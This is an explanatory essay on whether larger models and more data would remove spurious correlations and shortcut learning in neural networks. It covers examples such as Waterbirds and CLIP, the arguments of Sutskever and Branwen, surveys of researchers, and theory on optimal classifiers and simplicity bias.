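# The belief that larger models and more data would remove spurious correlations

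## What spurious correlations are and why scale was expected to remove them

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern that helps a model predict the right label in its training data but isn't part of what the label means. For example, cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a model can do well at identifying cows by detecting grass. Many supporters of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on many examples, expected such patterns to stop mattering once the networks had enough capacity and data.

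Suppose a developer gathers 100 photographs of cows, 95 on grass and 5 on sand. A rule that labels every image with a green background "cow" is right for the 95 cows on grass and wrong for the 5 on sand. Grass is a *spurious feature* because it usually appears with the label in these photographs but does not define it. The shape of the animal is a *core feature*, which defines the label and still predicts it when circumstances change. The green-background rule is a *shortcut*, a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature.

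An ordinary test will not expose this problem, because developers usually hold back a random part of their data for testing. The test photographs then have the same mix of grass and sand, and the rule again scores about 95%. The failure appears only under a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on later. If half the cows in a new region stand on sand, the rule misses that half.

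If we add 100 camels, 95 on sand and 5 on grass, and the rule labels every animal on sand "camel", its average accuracy over all 200 animals is still 95%. But it gets every cow on sand and every camel on grass wrong, and these are two of the four groups formed by combining label and background. *Worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy in the group where the model does worst, is therefore zero.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) measured this gap in real networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They made a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds, mostly water behind waterbirds and land behind landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard image network reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images but 60.0% in its worst group. The figures were 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA, a collection of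 celebrity faces, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark and the rarest group was blond men. These networks labelled at least 99.9% of their training images correctly in every group. They were *overparameterized*, meaning large enough to fit every training example, and they fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

Researchers still use worst-group accuracy, though they must define the groups in advance. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within the rare group of Waterbirds, and most existing remedies then lost much of their worst-group accuracy.

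The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). A commercial image service labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but its labels for a cow on a beach included "water", "beach" and "seashore" and not "cow". This was an illustration with a few pictures. The paper's main experiment used images from wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. A classifier had an error rate of 19% at the camera locations it had trained on and 41% at new ones. Cropping the images to the animal lowered these rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double, so the scenery around the animal is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The popular version with camels, in which a network sorts green landscapes from beige ones, is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019),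 though people sometimes retell it as an experimental result.

### How a network comes to rely on grass

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Training starts from random values. The network produces a prediction for each of a batch of labelled photographs, a loss function scores how far the predictions lie from the labels, and an optimizer nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the score. Then the cycle repeats, many thousands of times. The usual target is the average loss over the n training examples,

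(1/n) Σ loss(prediction for example i, label of example i),

and nothing in that expression depends on the reason a prediction came out right.

Earlier image programs relied on code that developers wrote to extract the features they thought mattered. A deep network derives its own internal features from the raw pixels, and these make up its *learned representation*. Developers no longer have to describe a cow in code, but the network also has no instruction to ignore the grass when identifying one.

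In a toy experiment from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of its image, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network learned to use position, and when the shapes moved it did no better than guessing. Shape and position both predicted the label perfectly in the training images, so nothing in those images indicated which one the network was meant to use. In such cases, networks often learn whichever feature is easier. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, describe a "simplicity bias" in which networks tend to favour a simple pattern, such as a background, over a complicated one, such as an animal's form, even when both predict equally well.

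Most developers begin with *pretraining* on a large general dataset instead of starting from random values for each new task. In image work, the usual dataset for many years was ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. *Fine-tuning* then continues the training on a smaller dataset for the specific task. Developers hope that general visual knowledge will carry over. The Waterbirds and wildlife-camera networks were both pretrained this way, so pretraining on that scale does not prevent the problem.

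CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, removed the need for task-specific training. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for a text. In each batch of N images and their N texts, training pulls the lists closer together for the N true pairs and pushes them apart for the other N² − N pairings. To sort cows from camels, a user writes "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel", and CLIP picks the sentence whose numbers are closest to those of the image. This is *zero-shot classification*, which means assigning labels in a task the model was not specifically trained for. CLIP correctly classified 76.2% of ImageNet images this way, matching a well-known earlier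 network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples.

### Older warnings, and one that is probably a legend

The worry is much older than deep learning. Psychologists know it from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions until investigators found that he was reading the questioner's face. In computer vision, Torralba and Efros warned in 2011 that image datasets have their own biases.

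The most retold warning about spurious correlations is a story about tanks. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to spot tanks among trees. The network seems to work well, but then someone notices that the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days (or the other way round), so the network has learned to tell the weather. Gwern Branwen collected versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found that they differ on nearly every detail, including the decade, the army, the number of photographs, and whether the giveaway was clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. None has been traced to a documented experiment. An early printed version from 1992, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Detecting Tanks*, already uses the word "legend".

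The tank story's most likely origin is a question from Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist. He recalled in a 2013 email that about fifty years earlier, after a talk on tank detection, he had suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone confirmed this. The tank project that best fits his account seems to have filtered out overall brightness, and its researchers recorded no such failure. Branwen accepts that datasets can mislead networks but thinks the story exaggerates the danger, partly because more data and more tasks should gradually eliminate such shortcuts.

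### Four meanings of "spurious"

Whether scale could remove spurious correlations depends on what "spurious" means, and researchers disagree about that. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal and arises by chance or through a third variable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, surveyed 200 papers, studied 65 of them closely, and found that machine-learning researchers mostly use other notions of spuriousness. They distinguish four, based on relevance, generalizability, human-likeness and harmfulness, but do not count how common each is.

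On the relevance reading, a model should use only what bears on the task. That depends on what someone intends the model to do, which extra photographs cannot show. ImageNet has a category for the tench, a freshwater fish, and one of its pictures shows an angler posing with his catch. The angler is irrelevant only because the dataset allows a single label per picture. In the case of birds and water, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer who wanted to classify habitats would count the background as relevant and the bird as spurious.

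Under the generalizability criterion, a correlation is spurious if it does not hold on data the model has not seen. This meaning of "spurious" best supports the case for scale, since broader data can show where a pattern fails. But Bell and Wang point out that if a correlation must hold in every conceivable circumstance, then all correlations are spurious, so someone has to decide which circumstances matter.

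Under the human-likeness criterion, a correlation is spurious if a person would not rely on it. For example, image networks often identify animals by the texture of their skin or fur, while people go by shape. A larger network could become steadily more accurate and reliable without processing images any more like a person does. In medical diagnosis, where developers hope to outperform doctors, some developers would welcome that difference.

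Scale should not be expected to remove a correlation that is called spurious because it is harmful. Most nurses in the world are women, so an image generator that draws every nurse as a woman is relying on a real and stable correlation, but critics still object. A larger and more faithful sample of the world would record that correlation more exactly.

The definitions of core and spurious features in the cow example combine relevance with generalizability. The hope that scale would remove spurious correlations makes most sense under these definitions.

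### Why scale looked like the cure

*Scale* means both the number of parameters in a model and the amount of data it trains on, and there was a plausible argument that increasing each would help remove spurious correlations. If grass accompanies cows in only 80% of the photographs, the other 20% are counterexamples, and *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) concludes that "grass cannot be 'cow'". A larger dataset contains more of these counterexamples, and a larger model has room for the complicated rule that gets both the exceptions and the typical cases right.

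However, more data can add exceptions without raising their proportion. If the collection grows from 100 cows to 100,000 at the same mix, it has 5,000 cows on sand, but the green-background rule still scores 95%. To weaken the rule, the developer needs cows from beaches, sheds and snowfields. That requires *data diversity*, which is variety in the sources and circumstances of the data. Arjovsky and colleagues make the related point that developers lose information when they pool and shuffle data from different sources. If grass appears behind 80% of the cows in one country and 90% in another, the difference is a clue that grass is not a stable sign of a cow.

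Whether more data removes a correlation also depends on where the correlation comes from. Steinmann and colleagues separate correlations that sampling created, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on pictures of waterbirds, from correlations that exist in the world. Collecting pictures from many more photographers should weaken the link between the signature and waterbirds. But even a perfect sample of the world's birds would preserve the link between waterbirds and water, because waterbirds spend their time there.

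By 2020 Geirhos and colleagues thought the evidence was already against the hope that very large datasets would sample the world well enough. They wrote that opportunities for shortcuts were not disappearing as datasets grew by orders of magnitude. A year later Radford and colleagues asked whether the known failures came from deep learning itself or only from ImageNet, which most of the studies had used. They reasoned that a zero-shot model "should not be able to exploit spurious correlations" specific to a dataset it never trained on. They added in a footnote that such a model can still exploit any correlation that its pretraining data and the test data share, which presumably includes the one between cows and grassy backgrounds.

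People who expect scale to help can mean quite different things by it, and the claims come in at least three strengths:

- **Weak:** scale reduces reliance on shortcuts. Worst-group accuracy should rise as models or datasets grow.
- **Middle:** scale removes the reliance. The gap between worst-group and average accuracy should close, or nearly so.
- **Strong:** scale removes it without anyone attending to the data. Nobody has to look for shortcuts, balance the groups or seek out varied sources.

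Evidence for the weak claim is easy to mistake for evidence for the others. CLIP shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on differently collected images by up to 75%, a large reduction that still left a gap. Its developers also deliberately sought varied data. To cover many visual concepts, they searched for images using 500,000 different queries and capped each query at 20,000 results. CLIP differed from earlier models in its size, in the amount and variety of its data, and in learning from text, so its success alone doesn't show which of these differences reduced the gap.

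## What researchers wrote and what they told surveys

Nearly everyone who wrote in favour of deep learning in the 2010s expected more data and larger networks to help, but very few wrote that this would remove spurious correlations. The famous statements of optimism are about accuracy, or about what AI systems would one day be able to do, and most never mention shortcuts. The clearest exception is Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), in which Branwen complained that the idea was unpopular.

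Readers today who know the example of the cow on the beach may misread "get more data" as a claim about spurious correlations, when the writer was thinking of translation quality. Well-known quotations also tend to come from people who later became influential, so they are a poor sample of what ordinary researchers thought. Surveys are better for that, but the main ones didn't ask about spurious correlations.

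### More data for more accuracy

Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, argued that people who work on language should stop looking for elegant theories and collect more text. All three worked at Google, which in 2006 had released word counts from a trillion words of unfiltered web pages. The pages were full of spelling and grammar mistakes, but the collection was a million times larger than an earlier, carefully annotated one, and the researchers thought its size outweighed the mistakes.

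Halevy and colleagues expected data to help by giving programs more to memorize. This is almost the opposite of the belief that scale cures shortcuts by pushing a program toward abstract rules. Halevy and colleagues thought memorization was a good policy for anyone with enough data, and they distrusted abstract representations, which they considered hard to learn and likely to lose information. They wrote that a collection of a billion or so examples comes close to containing every distinction a task requires. The translation programs of the time worked mostly from huge tables of stored phrases. By this reasoning, a program can recognize cows without learning what a cow is, provided it has stored so many examples, on so many surfaces, that any new photograph resembles an old one.

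One of their examples was a program James Hays and Alexei Efros had written to fill holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs. It did poorly when it had thousands of photographs to choose from and quite well when it had millions. Efros also co-wrote the 2011 warning about dataset bias, so a researcher could evidently be impressed by large datasets and still worry about their biases.

The deep network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 made the case for scale much more widely known. Its developers expected faster processors and bigger datasets to be enough for further gains, by which they meant a lower error rate on ImageNet's own test images, which share the biases of its training images. A few years later, Google Research's *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* asked whether accuracy would double with ten times as many images, or level off somewhere on the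 way to 300 times as many. The largest training set had hardly grown in five years, while networks had grown a great deal. An answer to the paper's question might not show whether more images would help a network recognize a cow on a beach.

By 2019 the success of simple algorithms on big datasets was so familiar that even *Less (Data) Is More*, a position paper arguing against big datasets, started from it and called it possibly the greatest surprise in twenty years of AI.

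### Sutskever's recipe

Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the 2012 network and later co-founded OpenAI, was more confident than most. He told an interviewer that anyone who trains a very large and deep network on a lot of data will "almost necessarily succeed" (Beyer, 2015, *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*). Slides from a 2016 University of Toronto course made the stronger claim that "success is guaranteed" with a big enough network, labelled training set and budget for processors.

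In *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning* (2015), Sutskever began by arguing that a good network must exist. People can recognize an object in about a tenth of a second, and a neuron fires at most a hundred times a second, so each neuron can fire only about ten times in that period. A ten-layer network with the right parameters should therefore be able to do whatever a person does in a tenth of a second.

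The second part of the argument is about data. If a network has P parameters, each stored in 32 bits, there are at most 2^(32P) different networks of that design. A theorem that Leslie Valiant published in 1984 implies, roughly, that every one of these networks will have a training error close to its test error once the number of training examples exceeds the base-2 logarithm of that count, 32P, by a small constant factor. A developer with that many examples who gets the training error down will therefore get the test error down too. In the interview with Beyer, Sutskever called a low test error "what you wanted from the start".

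This guarantee holds only when the test data come from the same source as the training data. The green-background rule for cows satisfies it, because the rule scores about 95% on both. Sutskever did ask for a dataset that was "large, representative" and cleanly labelled. If the data represent every place where people will use the model, no distribution shift remains, but collecting such data is the hard part of the problem.

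Sutskever also had a theory of how networks learn that seems odd in light of later work on shortcuts. He thought training works because real data contain "easy" correlations. A network learns the most obvious ones first and uses them to learn more complicated ones. As evidence, he offered the task of telling whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. This task has no easy correlations, because no weighted sum of the bits helps to predict the answer. He managed to train a network on strings of 25 and 29 bits but never on strings of 31.

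The experiment supports half of the theory, that training may not get started without something easy to learn first. It doesn't show that a network abandons the easy correlation after finding a better one. Grass behind a cow is an example of the blatant correlations that Sutskever treated as a first step toward learning better ones. The literature on shortcuts is largely about networks that keep relying on such correlations.

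### Hopes for learned representations

Another kind of optimism was about the features that networks learn from data. In a 2013 review of representation learning, Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent argued that a good representation should disentangle the separate causes of variation in the data. In a photograph, these might include the animal's identity, its pose, the light and the background. If a network managed this, a classifier could use the part that encodes the cow and ignore the part that encodes the grass. The three researchers presented this as a goal rather than something networks already did, and they expected it to require both data and suitable general assumptions built into the learning method.

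Other researchers made claims about existing networks. The 2013 DeCAF paper suggested that features taken from an ImageNet network reduce the bias between image collections. Around 2015, researchers commonly described image networks as combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte wrote that a network acquires complex knowledge of the shapes that go with each category. Anyone who believed this had a good reason to stop worrying about backgrounds and textures, whatever they thought about scale. Some of the complacency of those years may therefore have come from a mistaken picture of existing networks rather than from forecasts about larger ones.

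*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is probably the text people cite most often for faith in scale. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back on seventy years of AI and concluded that general methods that use growing computing power work best in the end, "and by a large margin". He argued that researchers who build their own knowledge into a system get ahead for a while and then fall behind. His evidence came from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

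Sutton's argument could be extended to shortcuts, implying that telling a network to ignore backgrounds would work less well than using more computation, because it builds in human knowledge. But Sutton was writing about which methods perform best, and a method can get the best score on every computer vision benchmark while relying on backgrounds, if the benchmark images have the same backgrounds as the training images.

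Critics thought the whole field had adopted this attitude. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* describes a "central dogma" of deep learning, that a new problem requires only new training examples, and calls Sutton's view dominant among deep-learning researchers. But the essay doesn't count how many researchers held that view, and it was written to explain why they were wrong.

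### Branwen's argument

Branwen wrote in response to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as the largest version of its predecessor, and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. *The Scaling Hypothesis* tries to explain why size should have this effect, and along the way it gives the most explicit argument that scale defeats superficial rules. It goes like this:

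1. A large network contains a vast number of smaller possible solutions, which Branwen calls sub-models. Training determines which of them shape its predictions.
2. Sub-models that memorize examples or use superficial features are the quickest to learn and the easiest to represent. Branwen's phrase for this is "neural nets are lazy".
3. If the model, the data or the computing budget is too small, or the data aren't varied enough, training ends at this stage. The network has a low loss but has missed important parts of the solution.
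4. As the data grow, the superficial sub-models run into more and more cases that they get wrong. They can cover these cases only by memorizing them, and eventually they become too bloated to compete.
5. At some point, perhaps suddenly, the abstract rule is the simplest thing that still predicts the data accurately, and the network ends up with it.
6. Larger models are therefore better, as long as there is enough data and computation to get them past the easy solutions.

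The main illustration is arithmetic. A network could probably store tens of thousands of worked additions in the space it would need for a general method of adding, so memorizing a small dataset takes less space than learning to add. But GPT-3's training text contained far more sums than a table of that size could hold, and the most compact way to predict them all is to use the general method.

Branwen had some experimental support for this too. When researchers trained game-playing programs on hundreds of levels of a video game, the programs learned those levels while getting worse at others. With thousands of levels, they began to do well on levels they hadn't seen. This fits the argument, but it is also evidence about data diversity, since every level is a new situation rather than another copy of an old one.

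For spurious correlations, the argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Addition suits the argument because a wrong rule for adding fails all the time. The rule that cows stand on grass fails on only 5% of the cows in the earlier example, and it would never fail if all the photographs came from pastures. Memorizing the exceptions can also be easy. The Waterbirds networks, for instance, had only 56 waterbirds on land to memorize. Memorizing 5,000 or five million exceptions is harder, but the argument doesn't establish when it becomes harder than learning the animal's shape.

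A related problem is that relying on a superficial rule may add very little to a model's prediction error. Branwen gives the example of a sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that always gets such pronouns right improves on one that guesses by less than 0.02 bits per character, whereas a model starts out at 8 bits per character and a person reaches about 0.7. Branwen concludes that the last small improvements are the most valuable, because only they require real understanding, and that larger models will reach them. One could equally conclude that training often puts very little pressure on a model to give up a shortcut.

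Branwen's claim in this essay is close to the strong claim, with data diversity as a condition. Branwen asks for data that are big and varied, so neither model size nor more of the same data is claimed to be enough. But once those ingredients are present, Branwen expects the right properties to follow ("it's going to happen"), including causal reasoning, and doesn't suggest that anyone will have to hunt for individual shortcuts. This goes further than the gradual improvement Branwen predicts in the essay on the tank legend.

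Branwen had doubts as well. The argument had long felt "too much like a magic trick", because it shows that a perfect predictor would have to understand the world but not that any feasible network would predict that well. There might not be enough text, or a network might go on absorbing surface facts forever. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because it worked and its loss kept falling along the curve that researchers had fitted to smaller models. This is decent evidence that scale produces new abilities, but much weaker evidence that it removes shortcuts, since a model can learn to add and still associate nurses with women.

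Sutskever later put the same thought in a more general form. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, quote him as saying in 2023 that predicting the next word well enough means understanding the reality that produced it. The two philosophers separate two claims that people make about scale. One is that error on held-out data falls as a power law,

error = a × C^k,

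where C is the computation spent on training, a is a constant and k lies between about −0.07 and −0.35. At those values, doubling the computation lowers the error by roughly 5% to 22%. The other claim is that new abilities appear as the error falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the first claim testable and the second untestable so far, because its supporters don't predict which abilities will appear or when.

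Their complaint applies to Branwen's fifth step. If a large model still relies on a shortcut, a believer can always reply that the model was too small or that its data weren't varied enough. To test the argument, someone would have to name a shortcut and a scale at which it should disappear.

### Doubters in the same years

Bengio, who had hoped for representations that separate cow from grass, soon published evidence that networks didn't have them. In 2017 Jason Jo and Bengio filtered images in ways that changed their fine statistical texture but left the objects recognizable to people. Networks trained on one version did worse on others, with a gap of up to 28%. Making the networks much deeper hardly reduced the gap. Jo and Bengio concluded that image networks tend to learn surface regularities of a dataset rather than abstract concepts.

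Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of neural networks, made a broader case in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* in 2018. He listed ten limits of deep learning, including its need for large amounts of data, its poor transfer to situations unlike the training data, and its inability to distinguish causation from correlation. Marcus wanted to combine neural networks with the older kind of AI that manipulates symbols. That put him at odds with Sutton in a way that Bengio never was, because one can accept Jo and Bengio's result and still look for the remedy within deep learning. The same is true of the 2020 warning by Geirhos and colleagues that larger datasets were not preventing models from learning shortcuts.

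The most useful reply to Branwen, *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* (nost, 2021), accepted most of the argument. It broke the enthusiasts' case into four steps: the loss will keep falling as developers add data and computation; it could keep falling until no pattern in the text is left to learn; a model that had learned every pattern would have a large share of all human abilities; and the improvement comes fast enough to matter.

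nost agreed with the first three and disputed the fourth. If a meaningful gain takes ten times more computation, somebody will pay for it. If it takes 10^100 times more, the theoretical guarantee is worthless. The abilities that people care about might be hidden in the very last sliver of loss, where the difference is too small to measure.

nost pointed out that on most tasks GPT-3, prompted with some worked examples, did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 could do much more than the prompts revealed, or the extra size had helped very little. nost thought bigger models would mostly make existing strengths more reliable and would not become "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't. Later models have proved that forecast wrong. The logical point still holds, however, and it applies better to shortcuts than to abilities in general. Even if a model with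 unlimited data would drop every spurious feature, a shortcut that raises the loss by only a thousandth of a bit could remain after any training run that anyone can afford.

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that AI models generalize dramatically worse than people do, and that the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research. Ten years earlier, he had said that a big network with a lot of data would almost necessarily succeed. He still didn't dismiss scale as useless, but he now described poor generalization as a basic problem in its own right.

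### What the surveys found

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with language, in May and June 2022. They asked respondents for their views on some thirty disputed questions and for a guess at how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement. Of the 480 people who finished the survey, 327 were in the target group, meaning they had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years.

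Only 17% of the survey's respondents agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. On average, respondents had guessed that 47% would agree. This was the survey's largest gap between what respondents believed and what they thought others believed.

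| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling will solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
| Better data and accuracy could, in principle, solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |

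In 2022, researchers overestimated how many of their colleagues had faith in scale, which suggests why people remember a consensus that may never have existed. Michael and colleagues suspect that public discussion of the latest large models gave a false impression of what the field thought. This is plausible, since the laboratories that believed in scale also produced the most striking results.

Some of the gap probably comes from the survey's format, though. Respondents chose their guesses from five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on), and someone with no idea will tend to choose the middle one, which pulls the average guess toward 50% for every statement. The table shows this pattern, with guesses too high for the unpopular views and too low for the popular ones. But the format can't explain the whole gap. Respondents also expected their colleagues to name hardware and data as the most likely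 source of the next decade's most influential advances, but the most common answer, at 33%, was better formulation of problems and tasks.

The survey's 327 respondents were about 5% of the people who qualified, and they may not have been representative. About 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main professional association. Only 3% were in China, and 73% were academics. Michael and colleagues recruited many of them through Twitter, where arguments about scale were common. A survey of OpenAI's staff might have had very different results. The critics who called Sutton's view dominant were describing deep-learning researchers in general, while the survey covered people who had written language papers. That is one way to reconcile the critics' description with the 17%. The other is that Sutton's claim is weaker than the one in the survey, since someone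 can think that general methods beat hand-built ones without thinking that the existing general methods will solve everything.

A respondent who agreed that scale would solve every important problem presumably thought it would deal with any spurious correlation serious enough to matter. We can infer very little from disagreement, because someone could expect larger models to stop relying on spurious correlations and still reject the statement over another problem, such as languages with hardly any written text. The 17% who agreed is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the share who expected scale to remove spurious correlations. Half of the respondents also thought that explicit linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, but that isn't a view about spurious correlations.

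The statement about ethics is more relevant, because many of the ethical complaints about language models at the time concerned stereotypes the models had absorbed from their training text. A quarter of respondents agreed that better data quality, coverage and model accuracy could in principle solve the main ethical problems. But coverage depends on how diverse the data is, and improving quality usually takes deliberate work, so even those who agreed weren't endorsing scale alone.

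In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About three quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of tasks. That is much harder than ignoring a spurious correlation, such as the one between cows and grass, so the result mainly confirms that the boldest hopes for scale were a minority view among academics.

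### Whether the older warnings went out of date

The paper that introduced CLIP comes closest to arguing that larger models and more data had removed spurious correlations. Radford and colleagues questioned whether the failures of networks trained on ImageNet would carry over to zero-shot models. They thought it reasonable to expect zero-shot models to have much higher *effective robustness*, meaning accuracy under distribution shift beyond what ordinary test accuracy predicts.

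The reason Radford and colleagues, including Sutskever, gave had little to do with scale, since a small model that never trained on ImageNet would be just as unable to learn patterns peculiar to it. They also didn't claim that the problem was solved. When they adapted CLIP to ImageNet, its accuracy there rose by 9.2 percentage points, but its average accuracy on differently collected images did not improve. They asked whether the gain came mainly from exploiting spurious correlations, and wrote that they had no confident answer.

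The dates of the warnings also suggest that researchers had not dismissed them. The example of the cow on the beach is from 2018, Waterbirds and *Invariant Risk Minimization* are from 2019, and the paper that popularized the term "shortcut learning" is from 2020. All of them appeared while enthusiasm for scale was growing, and Bell and Wang later surveyed 200 papers on spurious correlations. No prominent optimist seems to have written that this work was obsolete.

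But the practical advice of the time suggests that many people neglected such warnings without arguing against them. Sutskever ended his 2015 guide with thirteen recommendations and said that they covered "literally everything" a developer needs to train large networks successfully. They include advice on how to set the learning rate, how to choose the initial parameters and when to average several networks. Apart from the request for representative data, none would help a developer find a shortcut, and none involves testing the network on data from a different source.

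## Theory: when more data or capacity removes a shortcut

Branwen's argument that scale defeats superficial rules assumes that the better rule also fits the training data better, which isn't always true. If a spurious feature predicts the training labels better than the core feature does, the most accurate classifier uses the spurious feature, and a network with unlimited data and capacity will learn that classifier. If the core feature predicts the labels perfectly, the result depends on how training works, and theorists have found several ways that training can still end in a shortcut.

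### When the best classifier uses the shortcut

Suppose half the photographs in a collection show cows and half show camels, and a network can use two cues in each one. The animal's shape points to the right label 90% of the time, because some animals are far away or half hidden. The background points to the right label 95% of the time. Suppose also that the two cues' errors are independent, so a misleading background is no more common when the shape is unclear.

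| Shape | Background | Share of photographs if the background is right 95% of the time | Share if it is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 85.5% | 54% |
| wrong | right | 9.5% | 6% |
| right | wrong | 4.5% | 36% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.5% | 4% |

The background and shape cues conflict in 14% of the photographs. In those conflicts, the background is right about twice as often as the shape (9.5% of all photographs against 4.5%). The best possible classifier therefore follows the background in every conflict and scores 95%, compared with 90% for a classifier that uses only the shape.

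More photographs with the same mix only make the network's estimate of these odds more precise. A sample of 20 photographs might by chance contain more conflicts in which the shape is right than conflicts in which the background is, and the network would then learn to follow the shape, but this almost certainly won't happen with 20 million. Extra capacity doesn't help either, because two cues with two values each make only four cases, and a tiny network can already represent the best rule for them. If the background later matches the label only half the time, the accuracy of a network that follows the background falls to 50%, against 90% for one that follows the shape alone.

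Suppose the developer adds varied data, with cows on beaches and camels in meadows, until the background is right only 60% of the time. The shape is then right and the background wrong in 36% of cases, and the reverse holds in 6%, so when the two conflict, the odds are six to one in favour of the shape. The best classifier now follows the shape and is 90% accurate wherever the animals stand.

In general, the best classifier gives each independent cue a weight of ln(r / (1 − r)), where r is how often the cue is right, and adds up the weights for each class. The shape has a weight of 2.20. The background has a weight of 2.94 when it is right 95% of the time and 0.41 when it is right 60% of the time. A photograph can contain many weak cues, however. Six independent spurious cues that are each right 60% of the time have a combined weight of 2.43, which is more than the shape's, so the best classifier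 predicts against the shape whenever all six contradict it.

A larger network could help if the 90% reflected the limits of the network rather than of the photographs. If it could make out half-hidden animals well enough to be right 97% of the time, the odds in a conflict would be 0.0485 to 0.0285 in favour of the shape. The example counts against scale only where the input lacks the information needed.

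D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this kind of problem a structural failure. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. If the doctors knew things that the photograph didn't show, the most accurate classifier would have had to use the ink. But D'Amour and colleagues also point out that in many perception tasks the relevant part of the input determines the label almost with certainty. The hope that scale will remove shortcuts is most reasonable for those tasks.

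### Simplicity bias

Most photographs of cows show enough of the animal for a person to identify it. A rule based on shape could then be right every time, while the green-background rule is right only 95% of the time, so a network that made as few errors as possible on unlimited data would have to use shape. Yet networks fail on datasets like Waterbirds, even though the bird alone is enough to determine the label. One explanation is simplicity bias, in which training finds simple rules first and may never get to complicated ones.

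Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between two classes needs. If all the positive examples lie on one side of a point and all the negative ones on the other, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five stripes, the boundary needs four.

They then trained networks on data with 50 features, one simple and 49 complex ones with five stripes. Any one of these features was enough to predict every label. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its connection with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing. Shuffling all 49 complex features changed neither the networks' accuracy nor their confidence. The result was the same with 249 complex features and a network with 2,000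 hidden units.

Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Several standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

Shah and colleagues proved that training a network with one hidden layer can make the weight on a simple feature roughly √d times the weight on a three-stripe feature, where d is the number of inputs. The proof covers overparameterized networks, so extra capacity doesn't prevent the bias. But the simple feature in the proof always predicts the label correctly, so a network that relies on it makes no errors that training could correct.

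In the experiment more relevant to Branwen's argument, Shah and colleagues introduced such errors by making the simple feature right only 95% of the time, while each of the complex features, now with seven stripes, was still always right. The networks scored about 95% on new data and still ignored every complex feature. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks reached 100% with the same number of examples. The networks could therefore learn the better rule from that much data, but the presence of the simple feature stopped them. With the simple feature present, they also got 98% to almost 100% of their training examples right, so they fitted most of the exceptions without learning the rule that explained them.

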